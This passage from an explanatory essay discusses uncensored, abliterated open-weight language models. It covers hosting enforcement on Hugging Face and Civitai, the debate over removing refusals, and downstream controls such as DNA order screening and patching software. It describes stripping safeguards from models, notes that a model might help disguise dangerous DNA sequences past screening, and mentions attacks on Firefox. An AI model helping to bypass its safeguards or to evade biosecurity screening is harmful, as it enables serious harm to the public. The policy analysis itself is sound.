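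That excuse is weaker when a tool's purpose is obvious. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics of Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people run models online. Seven of nine popular image-editing tools undressed a woman in a test picture. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without consent, but only 3% of the Spaces in the audit checked their output. These are image tools, so the figure is weak evidence about language models, but it shows how far enforcement can lag behind a rule. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*, a company spokeswoman said its team was always working to identify content that breaks the guidelines, including content people report.

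Stricter enforcement on one site can move models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Language models would probably move in the same way, and many copies already exist elsewhere.

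Removal could still affect people who would use an uncensored model if it were the first search result but wouldn't go looking for one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this differs from giving the results to everyone.

Companies that rent out uncensored models have more control than a download site, because they can monitor customers and close accounts. They also take payments, so the pressure from payment processors that worked on Civitai could work on them. Identity checks would be an obvious start, though they would not affect models run on private machines.

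Defenders of uncensored models object that a platform would be restricting a tool because of what some users might do with it. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn". A narrower rule against models that their makers advertise for crime would not affect most security research, but for the same reason it would leave most uncensored models available.

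### Controls on what happens after the answer

An answer from an uncensored model does no physical harm until somebody acts on it. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may have to order DNA, and the manufacturer can screen the order for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory screening as a way to make society more resilient, and Transformer's contributors want more rigorous screening.

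DNA screening works against models already published, because the check doesn't depend on where the customer got the idea. It also reduces the harm from people who used only a search engine. In the invented example of 1,000 misusers, 10 succeed with a search engine and 30 with an uncensored model as good as the best closed one. If screening stopped four-fifths of those who would otherwise succeed, 2 would succeed with the search engine and 6 with the model. The uncensored model would then add 4 successes instead of 20.

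The four-fifths figure is also invented. Neither source measures how many dangerous orders screening would catch, so the case for screening rests more on reasoning than on results. Customers can avoid screening by using a supplier that doesn't check its orders, and a capable model might help them disguise a sequence. Screening also doesn't stop people who already have access to the virus, as the bird flu researcher whom Anthropic banned probably did.

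In hacking, the equivalent safeguard is to fix the flaw. Once a browser maker has fixed a bug and users have installed the update, even an uncensored model cannot exploit that bug against them. Open-weight models can help developers fix bugs sooner. Help Net Security reports that Nvidia and other companies have allied to promote open models in cyber defence, and that Cisco has published open-weight models that make it cheaper to find flaws in code. But users stay exposed until they install the update, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Transformer's contributors also call for stronger security standards at energy grids and other essential services.

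Fraud and propaganda have no such bottleneck, since the harmful message can go straight to the victim. Tse and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise manipulation. Labels that identify text as AI-generated are less promising here, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

These controls do not restrict access to models, so supporters of open weights have little reason to oppose them. However, they shift the cost of extra protection from the developer who decides to publish the model to DNA suppliers, software companies and hospitals.

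Tse and colleagues also make the decision to publish depend on how well society can cope. On their view, a model might be acceptable to release in a society that screens DNA orders and repairs its software quickly, but not in one that doesn't. But people everywhere can download the weights, including in countries that do neither. A developer who follows this reasoning would have to consider the least prepared places the model could affect, as well as its own country.
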